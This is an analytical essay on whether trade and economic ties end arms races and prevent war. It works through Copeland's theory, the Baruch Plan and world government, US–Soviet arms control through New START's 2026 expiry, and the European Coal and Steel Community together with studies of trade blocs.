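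Suppose a state gains 15 if trade continues and loses 20 if it is cut off, because its factories can't run without imported materials. A state twice as dependent would gain 30 or lose 40. The table shows the average value of peace to each state.

| Chance that trade continues | Less dependent state | More dependent state |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | +11.5 | +23 |
| **40%** | −6 | −12 |
| **20%** | −13 | −26 |

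If each state values war at −10, both prefer peace when trade is 90 per cent likely to continue. At 40 per cent, only the more dependent state prefers war, and at 20 per cent both do.

Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six things that Copeland thinks can make a partner less willing to keep trading with a state that depends on it. The partner may fear the dependent state's growth, run short of raw materials itself, or have a legislature that rejects its government's trade policy. Its willingness can also change with the dependent state's relations with other great powers, with unrest in a small country that both rely on, or with another great power's move against a third country.

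Fear of losing access to supplies can also drive an arms race. The dependent state builds a navy to protect its supplies, its trading partner becomes alarmed and restricts trade, and the restriction confirms the original fear. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral.

Copeland applied the theory to Germany in a 1996 article and again in the book. German industry needed imported food and ore, and German leaders saw other markets closing. The United States raised its tariffs in 1897, Canada began to favour British goods in the same period, and from 1903 the British politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for a tariff wall around the whole empire. In Copeland's account, these fears about trade added to a more basic fear that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. The fear of Russia is an example of the bargaining model's commitment problem, which trade does little to solve.

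The timing of the naval race does not fit Copeland's theory very well. The Liberals won a landslide in Britain in 1906 on a promise to keep free trade, which should have reassured Germany, yet Germany increased its warship building that year and again in 1908. Copeland could fairly reply that the Conservatives remained committed to tariffs and almost won both elections of 1910. But Britain never closed its market, so the spiral occurred without the trade restrictions the theory includes.

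### Objections to Copeland

Copeland examined 40 episodes of great-power conflict between 1790 and 1991. By his count, economic ties mattered in 30 of them, and his theory fitted almost all of those, while the liberal theory fitted about three. Morelli and Sonno object that he looked only at cases of conflict, so his list would omit any crises that trade prevented. Copeland did look at how tension rose and fell before each crisis, but Benjamin Fordham replies that every one of those periods still ended in a crisis (reviews collected in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). Fordham gives the long calm between Britain and the United States after their quarrel over Venezuela in 1895–96 as an example of what this leaves out.

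Fordham also doubts that the theory is as new as Copeland claims. He argues that the opportunity cost of war has always been the loss of future trade, and that scholars use present trade only because they can measure it. On this view, Copeland has corrected the liberal argument rather than replaced it. Copeland's point still matters for policy, because a government that wants trade to keep the peace must convince its rival that the trade will last.

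Germany is a difficult case for Copeland's claim that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions about war. Jack Snyder, who reviewed Copeland's book in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), had earlier explained German policy in *Myths of Empire* (1991) as a bargain between interest groups. Heavy industry and the navy got battleships, which alarmed Britain, and landowners got grain tariffs, which angered Russia. If that is right, the same coalition produced both the arms and the trade barriers, and German leaders had helped create the hostility they feared.

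Morelli and Sonno combine Martin and colleagues' two kinds of openness into one measure, the trade between two countries divided by their combined total imports. They likewise find that pairs with closer ties had fewer disputes. On this measure, Germany and Russia would have scored about 0.21 in 1913 and Britain and Germany about 0.11, yet Germany and Russia went to war first.

Using data from 1990 onwards, they also grouped pairs of neighbouring countries by how unequally the two countries' exports relied on foreign materials and parts. Closer trade ties went with fewer disputes in the more equal pairs, but they found no clear effect in the unequal pairs, which they take as support for Copeland's point about vulnerability. However, chance could explain the difference between the two estimates. The effect of oil differed more clearly. When only one country had oil and the oil lay near the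 border, the added risk of a dispute was about four times as large in the unequal pairs.

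## The United States and the Soviet Union

Unlike Britain and Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little. They built the two largest nuclear arsenals in history and later scrapped most of those weapons. They never went to war with each other, so this case is mainly evidence about weapons. In 1946, the United States also offered to put atomic energy under something close to a world government.

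### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the American government at the United Nations, proposed handing control of atomic energy to an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the authority should own or run all the dangerous parts of the industry. It would survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant able to make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and own what those plants produced. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that its scientists would be able to recognise misuse. States could keep safer activities, such as research reactors, under licence.

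Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. Only the Authority would be legally allowed to run dangerous plants, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to work out what it was for. But the plants would be spread around the world, and a government could seize one on its own soil. Baruch thought such a government might then have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

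Baruch wanted punishment to be quick and certain because the warning would be short. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto action against itself, so he proposed removing the veto for atomic offences. He did not specify the punishments. The Authority would have no army, so punishing a great power might well have meant the other members going to war against it.

The United States would keep its bombs until the states had agreed on a treaty, set up the Authority and its penalties, and got the controls working. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over everything it knew about making them. It would release some information earlier and give up control of its atomic plants in stages.

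### Why the two sides deadlocked

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention that put the steps in the opposite order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Early steps** | An international authority surveys uranium and takes over dangerous plants | All states ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months |
| **Later steps** | The United States disposes of its bombs | States work out how to check compliance |
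| **Punishment** | International, with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws |
| **Side more exposed in the meantime** | Soviet Union | United States |

Under Baruch's plan, foreign surveyors would have traveled around the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. If the process had then broken down, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and gained nothing. Baruch said the American promise to give up the bombs was subject to his country's constitutional processes, so the Senate could have blocked it. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. This was the commitment problem from the bargaining model, since each government wanted the other to be the first to give up something it could not get back.

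Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. According to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the new body would have decided by majority vote, and the United States had the majority. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported that the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The vote supported his objection, since he could expect to lose later votes on punishment by a similar margin.

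Better terms might not have produced an agreement. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The United States was also offering to give up an advantage that would not last. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

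### The case for a world government

Albert Einstein wanted to go much further than Baruch. In an *Atlantic Monthly* article of November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government with power over all military matters. He suggested that the Soviet Union write the first draft of the new government's constitution, to ease Soviet distrust. He feared that a world government might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more.

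Emery Reves argued for world government in *The Anatomy of Peace*, a 1945 bestseller. Towns and feudal lords had fought each other until a king or a national government took away their power to do so, and he expected nations to fight until a world government did the same to them. He thought treaties would not be enough, because each state could still judge its own disputes and arm itself in case others broke their word. World government had mainstream support. In 1949, more than a hundred members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make it an aim of American policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation.

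A world government would address arms races more directly than trade does. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would punish any state that armed, whether or not customers were willing to lose business. It would also protect any state that disarmed, which no trade agreement promises to do.

In *The Future of Mankind* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, with a return to barbarism after a huge loss of population, or with a single government holding all the major weapons. None of these happened. Russell was wrong to think that rival nuclear powers could not get through fifty years without a common government, but the world may have been lucky, so the outcome doesn't show that the risk was small.

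### The objections to it

People fear tyranny more from a world government than from an ordinary one because nobody could leave. Einstein escaped the Nazis by settling in the United States. Under a bad world government he would have had nowhere to go, and no foreign army could have overthrown it. Supporters of world government usually replied that they wanted a federation with limited powers. But a government able to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union would need overwhelming force, and a constitution is weak protection against a government that strong.

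A common government also does not guarantee peace. The American states had shared one for more than seventy years when the Civil War began in 1861, and that war killed more Americans than the two world wars together. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that people obey a government because they share a sense of community, that a government can't create this sense, and that the world had too little of it. The realist Kenneth Waltz later added that if states saw a world government coming, they would prepare to fight over who controlled it, which would also be an arms race.

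The most practical objection to a world government is that rivals would have to agree to it. In November 1947 four prominent Soviet scientists publicly told Einstein that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of American capitalists. Russell saw this difficulty. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, even at the risk of the kind of war he wanted a world government to prevent.

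Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, proposed a more gradual plan in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). All states would disarm together, by a tenth each year, as a UN police force grew. This avoids Baruch's problem of who goes first, but the last steps are much more dangerous than the early ones. Suppose one side hides 50 bombs while the other is honest. If both are allowed 6,000, the hidden bombs add less than 1 per cent to the cheater's arsenal. If the limit is 100, they add half. If it is zero, they give the cheater a nuclear monopoly. So two rivals can safely accept high limits with imperfect inspection, but to give up the weapons completely they would need nearly perfect inspection, or an authority strong enough to protect whichever of them had been deceived.

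### Limits without a common authority

After a long build-up, the two governments negotiated limits of the safer kind. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. Each side was partly responding to the other, as the definition of an arms race requires, but American totals fell after 1967 while Soviet totals kept climbing. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built whether America built or cut.

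| Agreement | Signed | Main limit for each side | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I** | 1972 | A freeze on missile launchers, and two sites for defence against missiles | Satellites and other remote methods |
| **SALT II** | 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | As for SALT I |
| **INF** | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site |
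| **START I** | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspectors, exchange of data |
| **New START** | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Inspectors, exchange of data |

The arms race continued after SALT I, which froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and both sides added warheads to their missiles. The Soviet stockpile nearly tripled between 1972 and 1986. The companion treaty limiting missile defences was more useful, because a government that expects its rival to shoot down most of its missiles will build more. SALT II stalled after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and the American Senate never ratified it, but both sides mostly kept to it until 1986.

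The INF Treaty was the first of these agreements to abolish a whole class of weapon. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Accepting inspectors was a bigger change for Moscow than destroying the missiles, because it had treated foreign inspection as spying for forty years. The two countries inspected each other without handing their factories to an international authority of the kind Baruch had wanted.

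Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay that credits arms control accords with cutting the two stockpiles by about 80 per cent. That figure is right, but the treaties were not the only cause. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The later cuts came after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

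### How much the rivals traded

The two countries traded goods worth about $4.5 billion in 1979, the peak of the decade, or less than 0.2 per cent of American GDP. In 1987, when they signed the INF Treaty, they traded about $1.9 billion, or roughly 0.04 per cent. Anglo-German trade in 1913 was about 4.5 per cent of each country's GDP, more than a hundred times the American share in 1987. American trade mattered somewhat more to the Soviet economy, which was smaller and needed the grain, but it was only around 1 per cent of Soviet foreign trade in 1987.

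The timing also does not fit the theory that economic ties end arms races. Trade grew quickly between 1972 and 1979, while the Soviet Union deployed new heavy missiles and began aiming the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, at Western Europe. When the two governments agreed to deep cuts, trade was less than half its 1979 level.

President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger tried to build economic ties with the Soviet Union, hoping that a stake in good relations would lead it to behave with more restraint. They linked progress on trade to progress on other matters. In the summer of 1972, Soviet buyers used American credit and export subsidies to buy around a quarter of the American wheat crop. Food prices rose in the United States, and the deal became known as the Great Grain Robbery. That October the two governments signed a trade agreement under which the Soviet Union would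 get the same low tariffs as most other countries.

Congress then added its own condition with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975. It denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main aim was to help Soviet Jews leave. Another amendment capped new credits at $300 million over four years, a trivial sum for the Soviet economy. Moscow cancelled the trade agreement within days. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

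In terms of the club model, Congress publicly asked for a politically difficult concession while cutting the benefit, b, to almost nothing. The Soviet government could have met the condition by letting every applicant leave and still built as many missiles as it liked, so the episode is poor evidence on whether trade can persuade a government to limit its weapons. It does show that a government offering trade as a reward has to be able to deliver it, and that a legislature with other priorities can prevent that.

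In January 1980, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan. Argentina, Canada and other exporters replaced most of it, much as other customers had replaced Austria-Hungary in Serbia's trade after 1906. American farmers complained, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

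### Brooks and Wohlforth against English

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the best economic explanation of the Soviet retreat in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and estimates commonly put Soviet military spending in the 1980s at 15 to 20 per cent of GDP, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States.

They add that Western companies increasingly developed and made advanced goods across several countries, sharing research costs and buying each part from whoever made it best. The Soviet Union and its allies were shut out of this, so they had to develop almost everything themselves and fell further behind in electronics and computing, which modern weapons depended on. The cost of isolation therefore rose each year even if nothing changed at home. On this account, Gorbachev cut forces and sought better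 relations because the old policy was becoming unaffordable, and many officials who disliked his ideas could see no good alternative.

Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002). He accepts that decline opened the way to change but denies that it determined which changes the leaders chose. Over several decades, a network of Soviet scholars and advisers had come to see their country as part of a wider European civilisation and had stopped seeing the West as a mortal enemy, and Gorbachev listened to them. English thinks a more conservative leader could have kept the old system going for years, with tighter discipline at home and continued hostility abroad.

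The timing supports English on this point. The Soviet economy had been in trouble for a decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, yet his predecessors kept arming. Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that leaders need time to recognise a decline, and that Gorbachev was chosen partly because others had recognised it. The terms Gorbachev accepted are harder for them to explain, because a government that only wanted to save money could have cut its forces quietly, without accepting foreign inspectors or giving up more than twice as many missiles as its rival.

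North Korea has been more isolated from world production than the Soviet Union ever was and has become much poorer than South Korea, yet it has built nuclear weapons. Its weapons cost far less in total than the Soviet Union's because it isn't trying to match a superpower, but its example shows that exclusion alone does not make a government disarm.

Even if Brooks and Wohlforth are entirely right, they have not described interdependence, because the Soviet Union had little trade with America to lose. It was attracted by the trade and technology it might gain. Copeland's theory can accommodate this more easily than one based on existing trade, because it looks at expected trade. Western governments were also running something like a club, since they jointly restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. But they never promised to admit the Soviet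 Union once it had cut its missiles to a certain number. Moscow had to guess what it would gain from restraint, and after 1975 it had good reason to expect very little.

### What nuclear deterrence explains

The simplest explanation of why the two countries never fought is that each could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack. No plausible loss of trade would have done as much harm. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that memories of the Second World War and satisfaction with the existing order would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. He may be right about cautious leaders in quiet years, but in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both Kennedy and Khrushchev feared nuclear war and made concessions to avoid it.

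Deterrence is a weaker explanation of the end of the race. It held both while the stockpiles grew and while they shrank, so it can't by itself account for the change. Fear of losing the ability to strike back drove much of the build-up. Still, deterrence probably made the cuts safer. A state with thousands of warheads, many on submarines, would not become defenceless if it lost some of them or if its rival hid a few. A similar miscount of tanks could decide a war between two conventional armies.

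### The limits that remain

New START, the last of these treaties, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data, although both sides said they still observed the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year, but WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington never formally answered. The Trump administration wants a treaty that includes China, which refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller.

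For a few days a substitute for New START looked possible. American and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed that new talks should start quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to Говорит Москва's *Рябков указал на отсутствие диалога России и США* (2026), Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the two countries had no bilateral dialogue on arms control, only occasional meetings at international events. In the same remarks, he was more hopeful about a deal with the United States over diesel fuel.

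Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. It also announces plans to produce and supply more refined fuel, but does not link them to the dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention a treaty to reduce weapons. The next day Ryabkov called it a possible starting point but saw no basis for expecting negotiations soon, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

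Some Cold War agreements survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches and keep centres open around the clock to prevent misunderstandings. It suggests that China could join these arrangements, and that all three countries might one day voluntarily limit themselves to 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, which China is unlikely to reach soon. But it warns that this promise could become unstable without formal verification.

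Warhead numbers have not surged so far. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them American or Russian, and that the total was still falling because both countries were dismantling retired weapons. However, the number available for use was rising. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*, which relays the same institute's figures, puts Russia's deployed warheads at 1,796, up from 1,588 in 2022, and America's at about 1,770. Both figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they do not show that either side broke it, because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. Part of the latest Russian increase comes from a revised estimate. Outsiders will find such changes harder to judge now that the treaty's official data are no longer available.

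The United States and Russia are both having trouble building new weapons. The American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. Kristensen and Korda attribute Russia's delays to Western sanctions, poor industrial performance and the competing needs of the war in Ukraine. Sanctions may be slowing the Russian programme by making parts harder to get, but they have not persuaded the government to stop it. China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year, and China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country. A new treaty between only the United States and Russia would not limit China's arsenal, which is the fastest-growing of the three.

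## The European Coal and Steel Community and later trade blocs

France and Germany raced to build up their armies before 1914 and again in the 1930s, and fought three wars between 1870 and 1945. War ended their arms race. Germany defeated France in 1940, and in 1945 the Allies conquered Germany and disbanded its armed forces. Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, so at most it helped to prevent a new race. Today neither government plans for a war with the other. People who believe that economic ties can bind rivals together cite this case more than any other, usually starting with the Community, and some proposals for controlling AI borrow from it.

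### Schuman's proposal and the treaty

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. Armies of the time depended on these industries for guns, shells, tanks and railways. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* gives the full text of his proposal. Schuman promised both countries coal and steel on identical terms, and said that shared production would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". He also wanted a United Nations representative to report publicly on the organisation twice a year.

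France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty on 18 April 1951. The treaty, reproduced in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), gave the High Authority nine members, no more than two from any one country, who could not take instructions from a government. The High Authority decided by majority vote, and its decisions were binding. The treaty abolished tariffs, quotas and subsidies for coal and steel within the Community. Governments and companies could appeal to a court of seven judges.

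A council of ministers had to approve the most important measures, normally by a majority that included at least one large producer, which in practice meant France or Germany. The two could block such a measure together, but neither could do so alone. Unlike the Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan, France and Germany faced no fixed majority of opponents among the other members.

Several of these powers made secret preparations for war harder. The High Authority could demand information from companies, check it, and fine them up to 1 per cent of their annual turnover for knowingly giving false answers. It could also make them submit their investment plans in advance, but could obstruct only those that relied on subsidies or similarly broke the treaty. In a serious shortage, the ministers would share out coal and steel by unanimous vote. If they could not agree, the High Authority would divide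 the supply among the members according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where it was produced. Germany therefore had no legal right to keep the coal of the Ruhr, its main industrial region, for itself.

But the treaty did not limit weapons, so a member could turn as much of its steel into tanks as it liked, and the others had no power to expel it. In terms of the club model, the benefit of membership may have been large, but a member had no chance of losing it by arming.

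Schuman also exaggerated when he called war materially impossible. The mines and mills stayed on national soil, and the High Authority had no police. A German government set on war could have taken over the Ruhr in a day, just as Baruch feared a state might seize the atomic plants on its territory. France would probably have had some warning, because it would have known a good deal about German steelworks.

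Governments also kept more control than the treaty's language suggests. In 1959, when coal was piling up unsold, the High Authority asked the ministers to declare a crisis so that it could impose production quotas, and they refused. Even so, the Community was more than a trade agreement, because its members gave up some control over materials needed for war and accepted an authority above them in coal and steel. This complicates its use as proof that rivals can make peace without a higher authority, since these six governments created one, even if it had no force of its own.

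### What each side gained

In 1950 West Germany was still under occupation. The Allies capped its steel output at 11.1 million tonnes a year, and an International Authority for the Ruhr decided how much of its coal, coke and steel the region had to export. France's plan to modernise its industry relied on coke from the Ruhr, but German mines charged foreign customers more than domestic ones. France could not expect the controls on German coal and steel to last, because the United States wanted German industry to help rebuild Western Europe and strengthen it against the Soviet Union. Schuman announced his plan two days before he met the American and British foreign ministers in London to discuss Germany's future.

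France got coke on the same terms as German mills, along with a say over German heavy industry that would outlast the occupation. It also got rules against cartels and large mergers, which it hoped would stop the old Ruhr combines from forming again. West Germany got equal treatment, since rules that also bound the French would replace controls that applied only to Germans. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer backed the plan before Schuman announced it publicly. The proposal initially left the Ruhr Authority's powers in place, but the Allies abolished the Authority once the Community was working. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that the plan's main purpose was to rescue French modernisation. If so, both governments had good reasons to sign without expecting the plan to prevent a war.

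The deal also eased the commitment problem from the bargaining model. France was in a strong position in 1950 but expected Germany to recover and overtake it. West Germany accepted limits on its coal and steel while it was still weak, which gave France more than a promise of future restraint. West Germany gave up little, because the Allies already controlled those industries, and it gained relief from the occupation in return. Two undefeated rivals could not make the same bargain, because each would have to give up control it already has.

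In 1926 steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar formed a cartel to share out production, but it did not stop Germany from rearming in the 1930s. Its members were companies interested in higher prices, and they had no authority over governments. That supports Schuman's view that his organisation would be different from a cartel, although Hitler would probably have ignored a High Authority too.

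### The European Defence Community

The six governments did try to pool their armies. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Western Europe. The French prime minister, René Pleven, did not want a German national army, and in October he proposed a European army in which Germans would serve in small units under a common command.

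In May 1952 the six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community. It would have put most of their forces in Europe under a single budget and banned weapons production without a licence from a joint commissariat. The treaty would have restrained an arms race far more directly than pooling steel, because a member could not legally have built up its own army against another.

The French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community treaty on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264. Followers of General de Gaulle did not want to give up the French army, and Communists opposed any plan to arm West Germany. Other deputies worried that France would have to balance Germany without Britain, which was staying out. The plan had also become less urgent since Stalin's death and the end of the fighting in Korea. The same Assembly had approved the coal and steel treaty less than three years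 before.

Within two months the governments agreed on a substitute. West Germany joined NATO, the American-led military alliance, in May 1955 and put its new army under allied command. Adenauer promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on German soil, an agency of the Western European Union checked that Germany kept to its arms limits, and Britain agreed to keep four divisions on the continent. These countries therefore used arms control within an alliance to control German weapons. The Treaty of Rome, which extended the common market to most other goods in 1957, let each member exempt its arms industry.

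France did not try to match the West German army, which eventually reached almost half a million soldiers. It did build a nuclear bomb, first tested in 1960, and keeping an advantage over Germany was one of several motives. But France hardly treated West Germany as its main enemy. In 1957 and 1958 the French, German and Italian defence ministers agreed to work together on nuclear weapons, though de Gaulle stopped the project when he returned to power.

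### Other reasons for the peace

Occupation explains both how the old arms race ended and why France felt safe enough to bargain. West Germany had no army in 1950 and could not run its own foreign policy. The three Western powers supervised the country through the Allied High Commission, and CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration* lists a talk that Jean Monnet, the plan's main author, gave to the commission on 23 May. Germany had nearly twice as many people as France in 1939, but division left West Germany with only about a fifth more in 1950. However, the occupation ended in 1955, so it can't explain the decades of peace since then.

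NATO better explains the peace of those decades. It dates from April 1949, thirteen months before Schuman's announcement, and American troops in Germany protected France from the Germans as well as the Soviets. CSIS estimates that NATO membership raises trade between two members by 12 to 27 per cent in the long run, so the alliance may have produced some of the trade that people credit with keeping the peace.

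Britain stayed out of the European communities until 1973 but did not resume its arms race with Germany. The coal and steel pool cannot explain this, though NATO can. Yet Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and went on arming against each other for decades. In 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there backed by the Greek government, and in January 1996 the two countries came close to war over an uninhabited islet. Only a few weeks earlier, Turkey had entered a customs union with the European Union, to which Greece belonged, so the 1996 crisis provides little evidence about whether trade agreements work.

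France and West Germany also shared a fear of the Soviet Union. In 1990 the realist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe's larger powers would start competing for security again if both superpowers withdrew. The Soviet army left, and France and Germany did not become rivals, which suggests that more than a common enemy held them together. But American troops stayed, so the prediction has not really been tested.

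Democracy has the strongest statistical support, since Oneal and Russett found that it reduced fatal disputes much more than trade did. But France and Germany were both democracies in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany was behind on its reparations, including coal deliveries. Defenders of the democratic explanation can fairly say that German democracy was only four years old and already in trouble.

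We can't tell from the six founders which explanation is right, because by 1955 all of them were democracies, belonged to NATO and feared the Soviet Union. The order of events suggests that occupation and the American guarantee made France and West Germany safe enough to pool their industries. The Community probably then helped by settling who would control the Ruhr, which had been a serious dispute even between democracies.

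### Do trade blocs reduce conflict?

Mansfield and Pevehouse (2000), in *Trade Blocs, Trade Flows, and International Conflict*, looked for the same effect in a larger sample of country pairs since the Second World War. They studied preferential trade agreements, whose members give each other better access to their markets than they give outsiders, and counted military disputes, not weapons. Pairs in the same agreement had fewer disputes than other pairs, and their risk of a dispute fell markedly as trade between them grew. Trade made relatively little difference between countries with no common agreement.

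The two researchers worked with David Bearce on a companion study of the years 1950 to 1985. According to Ohio State University's *Trade Agreements Help Prevent Military Conflicts, Study Shows* (2000), members were 30 to 45 per cent less likely to get into a dispute with each other. About 11 per cent of disputes between non-members became wars, compared with 2 per cent of those between members. Together, these figures would make war between members eight to ten times rarer. But the 2 per cent must rest on very few wars, so one more or one fewer could change it a lot.

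That count should include the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. Both were members of the Central American Common Market, and Honduras already resented how much more El Salvador gained from it.

The companion study found the same pattern whether or not the countries were allies or democracies. That is more encouraging for ending arms races than Ito's result, in which trade restrained only pairs of democracies. Mansfield's explanation is that a formal agreement assures each government that trade will continue, and Copeland thinks this assurance matters most.

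Trade agreements differ greatly in what they require of their members. *Regional integration and militarised interstate disputes* points out that Mansfield and Pevehouse counted every agreement notified to the World Trade Organization, including those between just two countries. In a free trade area, members drop tariffs on each other's goods but set their own tariffs on everyone else's. In a customs union, they share a common external tariff instead, and in a common market, workers and capital can also move freely.

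Vicard (2012), in *Trade, conflict, and political integration*, found that customs unions and common markets reduce the probability of war between members, while free trade areas and narrower agreements have no effect. A plausible reason is that members of these deeper blocs must give up their own trade policies and build institutions to run a common one. If Vicard is right, the Coal and Steel Community's High Authority and court may have done more to prevent war than the extra trade did. His evidence is about war, so it does not show that members of deeper blocs arm less.

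### Which countries sign

Vicard's results only partly fit the objection that countries on good terms sign trade agreements and would have stayed at peace without them. He found, as he had in a 2006 working paper, that deep agreements tend to join countries with many disputes, while shallow ones join countries with few. If good relations alone explained the link between agreements and peace, that link should have been strongest for shallow agreements.

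Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2010), in *The geography of conflicts and free trade agreements*, looked directly at who signs. In their model, an agreement is worth

(1 − r₁) × T + (r₀ − r₁) × W

where r₀ is the chance of war without the agreement, r₁ the chance with it, T the gain from extra trade and W the cost of a war. The first term is the trade gain, which the countries enjoy only if they stay at peace. The second is the benefit of a lower risk of war. They sign if the total exceeds the political cost of negotiating.

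The table compares two pairs of countries. The trade gain is 1 per cent of income, close to the three economists' estimate. The other numbers are only illustrative. A war costs 20 per cent of income, and the agreement cuts the risk of war by 30 per cent.

| | Old friends | Old enemies |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk of war without the agreement** | 2% | 20% |
| **Risk of war with it** | 1.4% | 14% |
| **Expected gain from trade** | 0.99% | 0.86% |
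| **Gain from the lower risk of war** | 0.12% | 1.20% |
| **Total value** | 1.11% | 2.06% |

If negotiating costs each government the equivalent of 1.5 per cent of income, only the old enemies sign. If a recent war has made voters so bitter that the cost is 3 per cent, even the old enemies don't sign.

The study tested this on trade agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It treated wars between 1870 and 1945 as a sign that a pair of countries was prone to conflict, and counted wars in the previous 20 years separately. Pairs with many old wars were more likely to sign an agreement, especially if they had a lot to gain from trade, while pairs with recent wars were less likely to. The pattern did not depend on Europe, though it was particularly strong there. The study also mentions Mercosur, the South American bloc, as meant partly to weaken the military in Argentina and Brazil.

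They also found that pairs of countries that had fought many wars long ago were more likely to sign a trade agreement if they were open to world trade. They suggest that governments use these local agreements to make up for depending less on their neighbours. Martin and colleagues had argued in 2008 that this weaker dependence raises the risk of war.

These results show that governments sign agreements as if they believed agreements prevent war, but not that the belief is correct. Martin and colleagues point out that most agreements date from the late 1990s or later, which leaves too little history to judge them by. They also note that Mansfield and Pevehouse's comparison of members with non-members cannot establish the direction of causation.

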